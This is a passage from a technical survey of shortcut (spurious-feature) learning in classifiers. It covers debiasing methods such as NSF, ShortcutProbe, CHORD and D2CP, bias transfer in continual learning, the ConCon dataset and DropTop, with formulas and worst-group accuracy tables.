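Here *B* is the strength of the shortcut relative to the core feature, and ρ is the share of examples in which the shortcut matches the label. *B* must exceed 1.05 when ρ is 95% and 1.41 when ρ is 75%. If *B* were 1 in the example, a cow on sand would be slightly closer to the cow centroid, and NSF would miss it. The paper also proves that the midpoint then equals, on average, the centroid that unbiased data would give.

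This result is compatible with Lin and colleagues' proof that inputs and labels alone cannot identify a shortcut, because the model also assumes that the core feature always matches the label, so only the shortcut has exceptions. That assumption fails in MCOLOR, the dataset where colour is the core feature, because colour contradicts the label in about 15% of images. NSF would probably treat those images as the minority and remove colour. If the core feature is both stronger and always right, no example crosses to another class and NSF leaves the features unchanged, which is safer than LfF's behaviour when its assumption fails.

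The fourth step uses only minority examples that return to their labelled class after the transformation. A camel labelled "cow" would stay near the other camels, so this filter should exclude many of the label errors that JTT would emphasise.

The choice of groups affects worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, this accuracy was 91.1% with the groups NSF found, 74.0% with random groups, and 72.6% with standard training.

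### Directions that act as shortcuts

*ShortcutProbe* represents a shortcut as a set of directions in feature space. The method starts with images from different classes that the network assigns to the same class. Suppose the network's score for "cow" is *a* + 2*b*, as in the earlier example of deep feature reweighting, where *a* stands for the animal and *b* for the background. A cow on grass scores 3 and a camel on grass scores 1. Both scores are positive, so the network classifies both images as cows. Only the background direction reproduces this result, because it gives both images a score of 2, while the animal direction gives the cow 1 and the camel −1.

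The method learns a matrix **A** whose *K* columns span the shortcut directions, and projects each image's features **v** onto them:

**s** = **A**(**A**ᵀ**A**)⁻¹**A**ᵀ**v**

It adjusts **A** until the existing last layer, given **s** alone, still predicts the class it predicted from **v**. A penalty keeps **s** close to **v**. It then retrains the last layer to minimise

λ *L*<sub>full</sub>/*L*<sub>shortcut</sub>

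so that the loss is low on the full features and high on the shortcut part. Even random directions helped somewhat in this second stage, so the directions the method finds account for only part of its gain.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, don't retrain anything. For each class, their method

1. cuts patches from images that the network assigns to the class, and splits the patches' features into ten non-negative concepts, such as vegetation or open water;
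2. takes each misclassified image and moves its features one step in the direction that reduces the loss, *a*′ = *a* − *d*∇*L*(*a*);
3. scores each concept by how often this step adds it to missed members of the class and removes it from images wrongly assigned to the class;
4. subtracts the concepts that score above 0.55 whenever the network makes a prediction.

A cow on sand that the network fails to recognize already has the shape of a cow, so the step mainly adds grass. A camel on grass that the network classifies as a cow has the grass but not the shape, so the step removes grass. The grass concept therefore gets a high score.

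On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, whereas removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA, it raised accuracy for the worst group from 43.4% to 53.8%. These gains are much smaller than those from retraining the last layer, but the method can be used when the network can't be retrained. It also produces image patches that show what each concept represents. On CelebA, one of the removed concepts seemed to capture the length and shape of hair, and none correlated strongly with gender.

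On coloured digits, removing the concepts above the threshold lowered worst-group accuracy. In a biased network, it fell from 31.2% to 23.0%, perhaps because the same concepts encoded both colour and shape. It also fell in a network without the colour bias, from 88.3% to 82.4%, so a concept above the threshold isn't necessarily a shortcut.

### Agreement across several feature spaces

A shortcut can be hard to see in a network's own features if other differences, such as pose, are larger. It may be clearer in the features of another network. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, extend NSF on this principle. Their method, CHORD,

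1. applies NSF's centroid rule in several feature spaces, each of which gives its own division of every class into majority and minority;
2. transfers each division to the network under correction as a list of images, and fits NSF's transformation there;
3. keeps the images that were closer to another class in that network and now return to their own;
4. gives more weight to images that several feature spaces support, and retrains the last layer on equal numbers of these and majority images.

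One of CHORD's feature spaces is the network's own. A second rescales the same features to give less weight to the directions in which images of the same class differ most. The others come from pretrained networks (six in the main image experiments) that CHORD discards after training.

This table shows worst-group accuracy in CHORD's comparison:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
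|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| NSF | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 74.3% | 79.9% |
| CHORD | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Surprisingly, methods without group labels beat Group DRO by ten points on CivilComments. The papers may have evaluated the groups differently, so the CivilComments column is better for comparing the unlabelled methods with each other. CHORD lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.6% to 90.8%.

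The other three benchmarks were CheXpert, which contains chest X-rays, and CREMA-D and MEAD, which contain recordings of actors expressing emotions. On CheXpert, worst-group accuracy was 31.2% with standard training, 70.2% with NSF and 71.4% with CHORD. *ShortcutProbe* reported 75.0%, from a lower baseline of 22.0%. CHORD raised worst-group accuracy from 59.6% to 67.0% on CREMA-D and from 48.4% to 52.8% on MEAD. The CREMA-D figures average five ways of defining the groups, including by sex, race and age, and CHORD improved on standard training under all five.

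CHORD can also start from a network's mistakes. In one CelebA test, Li and colleagues split each class by whether the network classified the image correctly. Retraining directly on a balanced sample from this split gave 44.4%. Adding the test in steps 2 and 3 raised this to 82.3%, and also using other networks' mistakes raised it to 84.5%. Much of CHORD's benefit therefore comes from checking a proposed group against the features.

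### When the groups follow something else

The largest difference within a class may be unrelated to the shortcut. Cows could divide by breed or pose, as in the left and right clusters above. A cluster can also have a high loss because its members resemble another class. Sohoni and colleagues call this inherent hardness, and group labels don't remove it. BPA would still give such a cluster more weight, but this would do little to reduce the model's reliance on grass.

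Bad divisions can also undo the benefit of good ones. When the CHORD study replaced the divisions of CelebA from all six pretrained networks with random ones of the same size, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1% to 75.3%, well below the 84.3% from the network's own features. Adding just one random division to those features did no harm.

### Where outside information enters

GEORGE and BPA find their clusters in the training set. Most of the later methods find the shortcut without group labels, but they need other things that the training set doesn't provide.

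| Method | Data besides the training set | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Validation set, to choose the final network | Optional pretrained features for clustering |
| BPA | None in the algorithm | None |
| NSF | Validation set, to fit the transformation | None |
| ShortcutProbe | Validation set, half for finding shortcuts and half for tuning | None |
| Gradient probes | Labelled audit set with enough mistakes | None |
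| CHORD | Validation set, for every step after standard training | Several pretrained networks |
| D2CP | Validation set with group labels, to choose the final network | Diffusion model and pretrained image network |

Held-out data are useful because a network usually fits its training images and so makes few mistakes on them. On Waterbirds, *ShortcutProbe* did barely better than standard training when it drew its images from the training set. Its experiments also test a simpler method, which trains a new last layer on held-out data using class labels instead of the group labels that deep feature reweighting (DFR) uses. Both methods used the same half of the validation set. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

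| Dataset | Standard training | New last layer, class labels only | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 72.2% | 83.4% |
| CheXpert | 22.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| CivilComments | 58.5% | 76.6% | 79.9% |

The simpler method achieved about 95% of ShortcutProbe's gain on Waterbirds and CheXpert, and 70% on CelebA. Part of this gain probably comes from correcting class imbalance, since only 15% of CelebA's validation faces are blond.

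Waterbirds is a particularly weak test because its validation set has balanced backgrounds, with 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each. Retraining on these images removes most of the correlation even if nobody knows that background matters. If NSF computes its centroids on the validation set, as CHORD does, its theorem can't explain its gain here, because ρ is 0.5 in balanced data and the theorem's condition doesn't hold. CelebA is better evidence because blond men make up only about 1% of its validation set.

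Pretrained networks are another source of representations that can reveal the bias. The networks that ShortcutProbe, CHORD and the gradient probes corrected on Waterbirds and CelebA all started from pretrained weights, and CHORD also uses features from six more pretrained networks. Over three separately trained CelebA networks, CHORD averaged 88.6% with these extra features and 82.9% without them. On MultiNLI, the extra features added only about one point to the 73.1% from the network's own features. Some pretrained networks, such as CLIP, learned from images paired with captions, which often mention backgrounds, hair and other likely shortcuts, so they can separate images by attributes that the task's labels don't cover. GEORGE also improved with pretrained features, and in some cases nearly matched Group DRO with true labels.

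*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces D2CP, which trains a diffusion model to rebuild each image from noise and a short list of concepts, each meant to capture one visual attribute. A simple classifier then learns to predict the class from the concepts. D2CP treats the concepts that contribute most to the classifier's confident predictions as the shortcut, which again assumes that the shortcut is the easy feature. It uses these concepts to infer a bias label for each image. Group DRO then uses the labels and a second set of inferred groups to train small additions to a frozen image network.

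D2CP reached 91.8% worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 90.8% on Waterbirds. To test the inferred labels, Zhao and colleagues trained the same network with random, inferred and true bias labels, without the second set of groups. The results were 68.5%, 88.7% and 89.8% on CelebA, and 75.3%, 83.3% and 90.4% on Waterbirds, where the inferred labels gave only about half the benefit of true ones. The inferred gender label was right for only 50.3% of blond men, the smallest group in CelebA's training set. Zhao and colleagues also chose the final network by its worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so D2CP still needs group labels for model selection, although it trains without them.

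A language model can contribute more explicit knowledge. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) ask one to propose shortcuts in text as short programs, such as a check for a negative word. They test whether a classifier uses a pattern by editing sentences to remove it while preserving the meaning, then measuring whether the prediction changes. Of ten patterns that predicted labels in MultiNLI, one classifier used nine and another used six, so a correlation in the data doesn't show that a network relies on it. Using the patterns as groups for DFR on CivilComments raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported with human labels. The language model can propose negation or mentions of religion from the start because of the text it was trained on, while a learner with only the classifier's training data would have to discover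 them.

### What could run on a stream

The centroid rule is the easiest part to transfer. In a single pass, a learner can keep a running sum and count for each class and compare each new image with the resulting averages. NSF's two group averages also need only running sums and counts, and its transformation has only two numbers per feature.

The main difficulty is that a streaming learner keeps changing the layers that produce the features, so a centroid computed an hour ago may no longer match the current features. The learner could recompute centroids from its replay buffer, but a small buffer holds few bias-conflicting images. A frozen pretrained network would keep old centroids valid. Storing its features instead of images would also take less storage, because 2,048 features take up about 8 kilobytes and an uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 150. However,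 the pretrained network would need to have useful features for classes that have not yet arrived.

Other steps need more data at once. GEORGE and BPA cluster a whole dataset after the first network has finished training, which took 100 passes over the data for BPA. BPA updates its weights with a moving average, so it could keep updating them as new data arrived, but it could not update its clusters this way. The gradient probes can remove a concept at prediction time with little computation, but they would have to extract the concepts again as the features changed. CHORD would have to run every image through each additional network while the image was still available.

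A streaming learner could hold out some of the data that arrives. Setting aside a tenth of the 1,000 cows and camels would provide about five bias-conflicting images, which is very few for finding a shortcut and leaves none for tuning. The centroid rule would also give wrong results on new classes, as rules based on mistakes do. An image of a horse could lie closer to the cow centroid than to the horse centroid only because the network has not yet learned to distinguish horses from cows.

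## What goes wrong when biased data arrive in sequence?

A network's mistakes and features are harder to interpret when new classes arrive over time. The network can also learn a shortcut from data that would show no bias if they all arrived together. A shortcut learned on one task can affect predictions on others, and methods that prevent forgetting can help preserve it.

### Shortcuts that exist only within a task

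*Spurious Features in Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2023) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cars from bikes in two tasks. In the first task, all cars are blue and all bikes are yellow. In the second, the colours are swapped. Colour separates the classes perfectly within each task, but if the tasks are the same size, it doesn't help predict the class when their data are combined. Lesort calls such a feature a local spurious feature.

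To define it, let *c*(*D*, *z*, *y*) be the correlation in a dataset *D* between the presence of feature *z* and class *y*. The feature is discriminative for *y* if

*c*(*D*, *z*, *y*) ≫ *c*(*D*, *z*, *y*′) for every other class *y*′

An ordinary shortcut predicts the label over the whole training sequence but not in the test data. A local spurious feature predicts the label within one task but not over the whole sequence, so it can cause errors even when the test data have the same distribution as all the training data combined.

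Legs, which distinguish dogs from birds in Kim and colleagues' example, are also a local spurious feature. Lesort points out that a learner can't determine whether a feature will remain useful without the later data.

The resulting errors can look like forgetting. Suppose the network learns "blue means car" in the first task and "yellow means car" in the second. Its accuracy on the first task drops from 100% to 0%. The standard formula counts this as 100 points of forgetting, although the network never learned what a car looks like. Preserving the first rule would not have helped, since applying it would misclassify every image in the second task.

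Some methods against forgetting would nevertheless try to preserve it, as Lesort (2022) argued in *Continual Feature Selection*. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), for example, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

*L*<sub>new</sub>(θ) + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> *F*<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>*)²

Here θ<sub>i</sub>* is the value of weight *i* after the earlier task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and *F*<sub>i</sub>, the Fisher information, estimates how much the earlier predictions depend on that weight. If the network used colour in the first task, the weights that detect colour have a high *F*<sub>i</sub>, so the penalty keeps them close to their earlier values. To switch from colour to shape, the network may have to get temporarily worse at the first task, which the penalty discourages.

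Replay seems better suited to the problem. If the learner mixes stored blue cars and yellow bikes into the second task, colour stops predicting the class. But Lee, Jung and Moon (2024) found in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that replay can fail when the tasks also differ in other ways. They trained a network to classify CelebA faces as young or old. In the first task, 99% of the women were young and 99% of the men were old. The second task reversed these proportions, so gender did not predict age in the combined data.

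Bias here is the gap in accuracy between men and women, averaged over the two age classes. With the largest replay memory tested, the gap was about 3 points on both tasks when the faces were otherwise similar. But when all faces had closed mouths in the first task and open mouths in the second, the gap was 63 points on the first task and 44 on the second. The network could apparently use the mouth to tell which task a face came from, and then apply that task's shortcut. It classified 163 of 250 old women in the first task as young, and 158 of 250 young women in the second task as old. Tasks usually differ in more than their shortcuts, so replay may often leave local spurious features in place.

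### Bias transfer

In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues studied tasks that are biased in the ordinary sense. They used three datasets to test whether a shortcut in one task affects predictions on other tasks that have no such bias.

| Dataset | What the network predicts | Shortcut | How the tasks differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100S | Object | Colour or greyscale | Ten new classes per task; the network is told the task at test time |
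| CelebA | Young or old | Gender | Same classes, different facial attributes |
| Split ImageNet-100C | Object | Visual noise | Ten new classes per task; the network is not told the task |

In Split CIFAR-100S, half the classes in a biased task appear mostly in colour and the other half mostly in greyscale. The bias has seven levels, from level 0, where each class is split evenly between colour and greyscale, to level 6, where 99% of each class's images are of one kind. CelebA uses the same range. In Split ImageNet-100C, the level determines how many images of one class per task contain noise.

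For the two object datasets, the researchers could make a second copy of each test image with only the shortcut changed, such as a greyscale copy of a colour photograph. This allowed them to measure the bias-flipped misclassification rate (BMR):

BMR = (correctly classified images that the network gets wrong after the change) / (all correctly classified images)

If a network classifies 80 images correctly and then gets 20 of them wrong when only the colour changes, its BMR is 25%. For faces, where copies that differ in only one attribute are hard to make, the measure is the accuracy gap between men and women.

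Continual-learning methods have to balance stability, which means keeping what the network has learned, against plasticity, which means learning new tasks well. Lee and colleagues varied each method's settings to shift this balance. They scored each setting as the amount of forgetting minus the accuracy lost on new tasks relative to simple fine-tuning, which trains on each task in turn without protecting against forgetting. They then compared networks with similar scores, with and without a biased task.

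To test forward transfer, they made the first of two tasks biased and measured the bias on the second. With fine-tuning on Split CIFAR-100S, the second task's BMR rose only slightly, from 10.72% to 11.53%. Methods that prevent forgetting produced larger increases, which mostly grew as the settings favoured stability. To test backward transfer, they made the second task biased and measured the bias on the first. The increase in bias was largest with fine-tuning and grew with plasticity. Adjusting the balance between stability and plasticity therefore reduces one kind of transfer but increases the other.

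The network also represented colour and greyscale images from the second task less similarly when EWC protected the earlier weights more strongly or the first task was more biased. Accuracy on both object datasets was about the same with and without the biased task, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the higher BMR, and someone who monitored only accuracy could miss the transfer.

Bias transfer can last through many tasks. A bias in the first of ten tasks usually raised the BMR on the tenth. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, the 2023 preprint of this work, notes that the colour bias could persist through nine unbiased tasks, especially when the settings favoured stability.

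Biases can also accumulate. In sequences of five tasks, the BMR on the unbiased last task rose with the number of earlier tasks with a colour bias. Different biases accumulated too. When the first CelebA task had a gender bias and the second a bias towards smiling, the network usually showed more of both on the third. Lee and colleagues found similar transfer between satellite photographs from different years, and between MultiNLI and a similar collection of sentence pairs.

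All the networks in the main experiments trained for 50 or 70 passes over each task, so the results apply only indirectly to streaming. Bias transfer might be stronger in a single pass, because the Waterbirds network described earlier relied far more on backgrounds after one pass than after 300. But a single pass also gives the network less time to overwrite what it learned from earlier tasks, which could reduce backward transfer.

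### Balancing the replay buffer with group labels

To reduce this bias, Lee and colleagues propose group-class balanced greedy sampling (BGS), which combines a balanced memory with the retraining step of DFR. It can be added to an existing continual-learning method and works as follows:

1. While the network learns the tasks, store images so that every combination of class and shortcut value has an equal share of the memory.
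2. When the memory is full and an underrepresented group appears, remove an image from the largest group to make room.
3. After training, fit a new last layer on the balanced memory.

A memory of *K* images has room for *K*/(|*L*| × |*A*|) images per group, where |*L*| is the number of classes seen so far and |*A*| is the number of shortcut values. With 2,000 images, 100 classes and two shortcut values, each group gets ten.

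The table shows results over ten tasks for the object datasets and eight for CelebA, where the network had to recognise blond hair. The bias column gives the accuracy gap for CelebA and the BMR for the object datasets.

| Dataset and method | Memory with BGS | Accuracy, without → with BGS | Bias, without → with BGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100S, LWF | 2,000 | 67.8% → 70.8% | 28.3% → 18.0% |
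| Split CIFAR-100S, replay | 2,000 | 67.9% → 66.3% | 25.6% → 18.1% |
| CelebA, EWC | 320 | 95.0% → 89.7% | 28.4% → 16.7% |
| Split ImageNet-100C, iCaRL | 2,000 | 36.8% → 41.8% | 34.6% → 12.9% |

LWF (learning without forgetting) trains the network to keep its earlier outputs while it learns new tasks, and stores no past images. Its gain in accuracy with BGS may therefore come partly from the added memory. Ordinary replay is a fairer comparison because it has the same memory with or without BGS. In that comparison, BGS reduced bias by 7.5 points but also lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Adding Group DRO to LWF reduced the BMR only to 26.1%.

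BGS retrains only the last layer, so the features can remain biased and affect later tasks. It also needs a group label for every image it considers storing, so it cannot be used when the bias is unknown. The preprint's example is a version of ImageNet in which watermarks were the shortcut for cartons. The researchers could measure that bias by adding watermarks to test images, but they could not apply BGS because nobody had recorded which training images had watermarks.

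### When every task has a different shortcut

A later task can reveal that an earlier shortcut was unreliable only if it contains examples that contradict the shortcut. Lesort tested a network on ten tasks made from CIFAR-10. In each task, the network had to make the same distinction, roughly between vehicles and animals, but small squares in two new colours marked the two classes. The test images had no squares.

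When every training image had a square, all the methods averaged below 70% accuracy, compared with 96.7% for a network trained on images without squares. The network could learn each new pair of colours in addition to the old ones, so training on the new colours did little to stop it using the old ones. Some methods that treat past tasks as environments and look for invariant features did better than replay in this setting, but IRM did poorly. When no more than 75% of the images had squares, these methods lost their advantage, and ordinary replay and fine-tuning did best.

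In *Where is the Truth?*, Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2025) worked out when a sequence of tasks rules out such a solution. They built a dataset called ConCon from computer-generated images of four objects each. In all three tasks, an image is positive if it contains both a sphere and a small cube. Each task also has its own shortcut: a blue object in the first, a metal object in the second and a large object in the third.

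Let *g* mean that an image contains a sphere and a small cube, *c*<sub>t</sub> that it contains the shortcut of task *t*, and *r* that the network classifies it as positive. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". In the version that Busch and colleagues call strict, the images in task *t* satisfy

- *g* ∧ *c*<sub>t</sub> if they are positive
- ¬*g* ∧ ¬*c*<sub>t</sub> if they are negative

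A network that gets every image in the task right must therefore call an image positive when both *g* and *c*<sub>t</sub> hold, and negative when neither does:

*g* ∧ *c*<sub>t</sub> ⇒ *r* ⇒ *g* ∨ *c*<sub>t</sub>

Within the first task, both "contains a sphere and a small cube" and "contains a blue object" meet this condition. To get all three tasks right, the network has to meet all three conditions at once. The left sides combine with "or" and the right sides with "and", which gives

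*g* ∧ (*c*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *c*<sub>2</sub> ∨ *c*<sub>3</sub>) ⇒ *r* ⇒ *g* ∨ (*c*<sub>1</sub> ∧ *c*<sub>2</sub> ∧ *c*<sub>3</sub>)

The blue rule and the rule "contains a blue, metal or large object" now both fail, because the second task can include a negative image with a blue object. The simplest rule that fits is *g* itself, and the conditions leave only two kinds of image undecided: those that satisfy *g* but contain none of the shortcuts, and those that don't satisfy *g* but contain all three.

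In the disjoint version, each shortcut appears only in the positive images of its own task. Positive images contain exactly one shortcut and negative images contain none, so the combined condition is weaker:

*g* ∧ (exactly one of *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>, *c*<sub>3</sub>) ⇒ *r* ⇒ *g* ∨ *c*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *c*<sub>2</sub> ∨ *c*<sub>3</sub>

The rule "contains a blue, metal or large object" now classifies every training image correctly without referring to spheres or cubes. No amount of memory can correct this rule, because no training image contradicts it.

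The next table compares ways of training a standard image network. "Joint" training uses all three tasks from the start. "Cumulative" training adds each new task's data to all the earlier data and continues from the current weights. "Shuffled" training is also cumulative, but first spreads the images randomly across the three stages, so that no stage has its own shortcut. In the unbiased test set, the shortcuts are unrelated to the answer, and guessing would score 50%.

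| Training | Strict: first task, at the end | Strict: unbiased test | Disjoint: first task, at the end | Disjoint: unbiased test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 98.2% | 95.7% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Shuffled | 95.2% | 89.5% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Cumulative | 85.9% | 72.6% | 100.0% | 49.9% |
| Replay, 100 images | 54.6% | 51.0% | 100.0% | 50.1% |
| BGS, 100 images | 50.1% | 49.5% | 95.1% | 50.4% |
| New subnetwork for each task | 100.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 47.9% |
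| One task after another | 49.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.1% |

In the disjoint case, replay prevented forgetting completely, but neither it nor joint training beat guessing on the unbiased test. The network was capable of learning the right rule, since it scored 97.0% after training on unbiased images. In the strict case, adding a subnetwork for each task also prevented forgetting, but it preserved three separate shortcuts.

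BGS failed despite its balanced memory. In the first task, every positive image contains a blue object and no negative image does, so two of the four groups are empty and BGS has no samples from them to balance the memory with.

### Why keeping all the data is not enough

In the strict case, cumulative training ends with the same images as joint training, but its accuracy on the unbiased test is 23 points lower. The blue rule fails from the start in joint training, whereas in cumulative training the network first makes 50 passes over a task in which the rule is always right. It then starts the second task, where it sees all the images together, with the resulting weights.

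When images that contradict the blue rule arrive, the network can either replace the rule or keep parts of it and memorise the exceptions. The results suggest that it memorised a good deal. After the third task, the network classified 99.7% of its training images correctly, but only 86 to 91% of new images from the same three tasks. Joint training reached 98 to 99% on them. Busch and colleagues also conclude that cumulative training overfits much more, but they have not established why.

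The shuffled version lost about 6 points compared with joint training, so adding data in stages does some harm even when the shortcuts are mixed. The other 17 points of the gap come from giving each stage its own shortcut. These figures are approximate, since cumulative accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across runs.

The gap also depends on the model. Busch and colleagues tested a second model that first extracts each object's shape, size, colour and material, then learns a rule from these properties. Its accuracy on the unbiased test was 70.8% with joint training and 69.9% with cumulative training. The order of the data made almost no difference to this model, though it was less accurate overall.

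Two tests on ImageNet suggest that the problem may also occur in real photographs. In one, the network learned six classes in three pairs, starting with arctic foxes and jellyfish, which it could largely tell apart by colour. Accuracy was 91.7% with joint training and 89.3% with cumulative training. In the larger test, which grouped 24 kinds of animal and object into six classes, the gap was 5.6 points. Neither test included a shuffled version, so some of the difference may come from training in stages rather than from colour shortcuts.

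Cumulative training is not possible on a stream. A learner that sees the data only once would have less opportunity to memorise exceptions, but also less opportunity to replace a rule it learned earlier. The strict results show that storing more examples may not be enough if the network has already learned a shortcut.

### Does earlier learning make new shortcuts more attractive?

The Einstellung Rigidity Index takes its name from a psychological effect in which a familiar strategy keeps people from finding a better one. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, designed it to test whether continual learning has a similar effect on networks. It compares a network that has already learned an earlier task with one that starts from random weights, using three measures on images with a suspected shortcut:

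- **Adaptation delay** is how many more passes the continual learner needs to reach a chosen accuracy.
- **Performance deficit** is how much lower its final accuracy is.
- **Relative reliance** is Δ<sub>CL</sub> − Δ<sub>S</sub>, where Δ is a network's accuracy with the shortcut present minus its accuracy with the shortcut covered. CL stands for the continual learner and S for the network that starts from scratch.

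The warning sign is a continual learner that learns faster and ends up at least as accurate, but depends more on the shortcut. Its apparent progress would then come from the shortcut rather than useful earlier knowledge.

Gu and Shi trained networks on eight broad categories from CIFAR-100, then on four new ones. They put a small magenta patch in the top-left corner of every image in two of the new categories. At test time, they also covered the patch with a black square. The table shows accuracy on the two categories with patches.

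| Network | Patch visible | Patch covered | Difference Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 62.8% | 60.8% | +2.0 points |
| Fine-tuning | 60.0% | 69.5% | −9.5 points |
| EWC | 60.6% | 69.1% | −8.5 points |
| DER++ (replay) | 60.1% | 67.6% | −7.5 points |
| Generated replay images | 38.1% | 50.2% | −12.1 points |

The network trained from scratch relied slightly on the patch, but the continual learners did better without it. Most of them also learned faster, although their final accuracy with the patch visible was 2 to 3 points lower. Gu and Shi conclude that the patch distracted these networks and that the results do not indicate the kind of rigidity they were looking for.

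This doesn't contradict the evidence for bias transfer. The patch appeared only in the second phase, so the experiment tested whether earlier training without a shortcut makes a network more likely to adopt a new one, not whether a shortcut learned earlier persists. The patch was also a limited shortcut, because it was the same in both categories and couldn't help the network tell them apart.

The networks could make up to 50 passes over the second phase, so this study also differs from streaming. The index is difficult to use when the bias is unknown, because someone has to know what to cover. Gu and Shi suggest covering the regions that most influence the network's predictions, but those regions could contain core features too.

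### Uneven forgetting in deepfake detection

Deepfake detectors have to learn a sequence of tasks because new ways of generating fake faces keep appearing. In *Time to Fake It*, Das, Böse and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 11 datasets in order of release, using only the labels "real" and "fake". They used annotations of age, gender and skin tone to compare results between groups on the test images.

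They tested six continual-learning methods, along with fine-tuning and a version that kept all the earlier data. Keeping all the data held average accuracy close to 99%, while fine-tuning fell to 46.6% by the fifth dataset. By the end, the replay method DER++ averaged about 88%. SOYO, which learns a separate set of prompts (small learned inputs) for each task and chooses one set for each image, averaged about 93%.

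These averages hid large differences between groups. One of the four fairness measures compares accuracy across groups on a scale from 0 (equal accuracy) to 1. The table shows this measure on the first dataset, before and after training on the other ten.

| Training | Age | Gender | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset only | 0.060 | 0.002 | 0.070 |
| All 11, with all data kept | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.062 |
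| All 11, fine-tuning | 0.104 | 0.119 | 0.414 |
| All 11, DER++ | 0.215 | 0.029 | 0.288 |
| All 11, SOYO | 0.137 | 0.012 | 0.547 |

SOYO had the highest average accuracy of the six methods but a wider skin-tone gap than fine-tuning. Results varied between methods and measures. For example, SOYO kept the gender gap small, and DER++ had a smaller skin-tone gap than fine-tuning but a wider age gap.

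Das and colleagues did not identify a shortcut behind these gaps, but they suspect that the networks forget features that matter for particular groups. Keeping all the data largely prevented the problem, unlike in ConCon, but these tasks were not designed to each contain a different perfect shortcut.

A shortage of training images explains only part of the gap. In a replay buffer, each group's share closely followed its share of the data, so smaller groups were rehearsed less. But SOYO chose the correct task's prompts for fewer than half of the images of people with darker skin, compared with 50 to 60% for lighter skin, even though darker skin was more common in the training data. A buffer with equal numbers from each group might therefore not remove the difference, and building one would require demographic labels, which the detectors did not have during training.

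## How does DropTop debias in a single pass?

DropTop works in a single pass and needs only class labels and a replay buffer, without the group labels that BGS requires. During training, it hides the positions in each image where the network responds most strongly, on the assumption that these contain the shortcut.

In *Online Prototype Learning for Online Continual Learning*, Wei, Ye and colleagues (2023) identified shortcuts as the key factor limiting streaming learners, and claimed to be first. Kim and colleagues, who published DropTop at the AAAI conference in 2024, also call theirs the first work to address shortcut bias in online continual learning. In Wei and Ye's example, a network uses blue sky and green grass to tell aeroplanes from cats, and has to change when birds and deer arrive. Their method, OnPro, encourages the network to learn features typical of each class, whereas DropTop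 tries to locate the shortcut in each image and remove it.

### How DropTop defines a shortcut

Let *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) be the value of feature *i* for an image *x*. Kim and colleagues compare its average strength on data the network has seen, *X*, and on data it has not seen, *X̃*. For two thresholds ρ and ε,

- a shortcut has E<sub>x∼X</sub>|*f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)| ≥ ρ and E<sub>x̃∼X̃</sub>|*f*<sub>i</sub>(*x̃*)| ≥ ε
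- a non-shortcut has E<sub>x∼X</sub>|*f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)| ≥ ρ and E<sub>x̃∼X̃</sub>|*f*<sub>i</sub>(*x̃*)| < ε

By this definition, a feature that detects a dog's legs is a shortcut, because horses will activate it too.

This definition does not involve the label, so it can differ from the usual meaning of a shortcut. Grass would be a non-shortcut if no unseen class appeared on grass, even though a network that relied on it would still misclassify a cow on sand. The definition also depends on data that has not yet arrived, so a streaming learner cannot apply it.

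DropTop therefore depends on a further assumption, which is that shortcuts activate more strongly than other features:

E<sub>s∈S</sub>|*f*<sub>s</sub>(*x*)| > E<sub>n∈N</sub>|*f*<sub>n</sub>(*x*)|

Here *S* is the set of shortcut features and *N* the set of non-shortcut features. Kim and colleagues base the inequality on the tendency of networks to learn easy features first. But the inequality concerns values that enter the last layer, while DropTop removes positions from the first layer's output. So even if the inequality holds, the positions with the strongest activations in an image may not be where the shortcut is.

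### Do shortcuts slow new learning and cause forgetting?

Kim and colleagues give two short proofs that shortcuts harm a streaming learner. The first considers a shortcut from one task that is also active on images from the next. They conclude that the shortcut no longer distinguishes between classes, so the network must find a new feature from a poor starting point and learns more slowly.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the definition requires only that the feature is active on average over the new images. It could still be much more active for one new class than for another. For example, sky might separate birds from dogs in the first task and aeroplanes from cars in the second. The network would then learn the second task faster because of the shortcut, and the bias would transfer.

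The second argument, about forgetting, is that the last layer adds up each feature's contribution to a class score, so a shortcut for a new class also raises that class's score on old images that contain the shortcut. This explains how errors can arise, but not how often they do. Suppose grass adds 2 to the score for "horse" on an old image of a cow. The network still answers correctly if the other features give "cow" a lead of 3, but not if the lead is 1. The assumption about activation doesn't determine which case applies, because each contribution also depends on the last layer's weights. Both arguments are better read as explanations of possible harm than as proofs.

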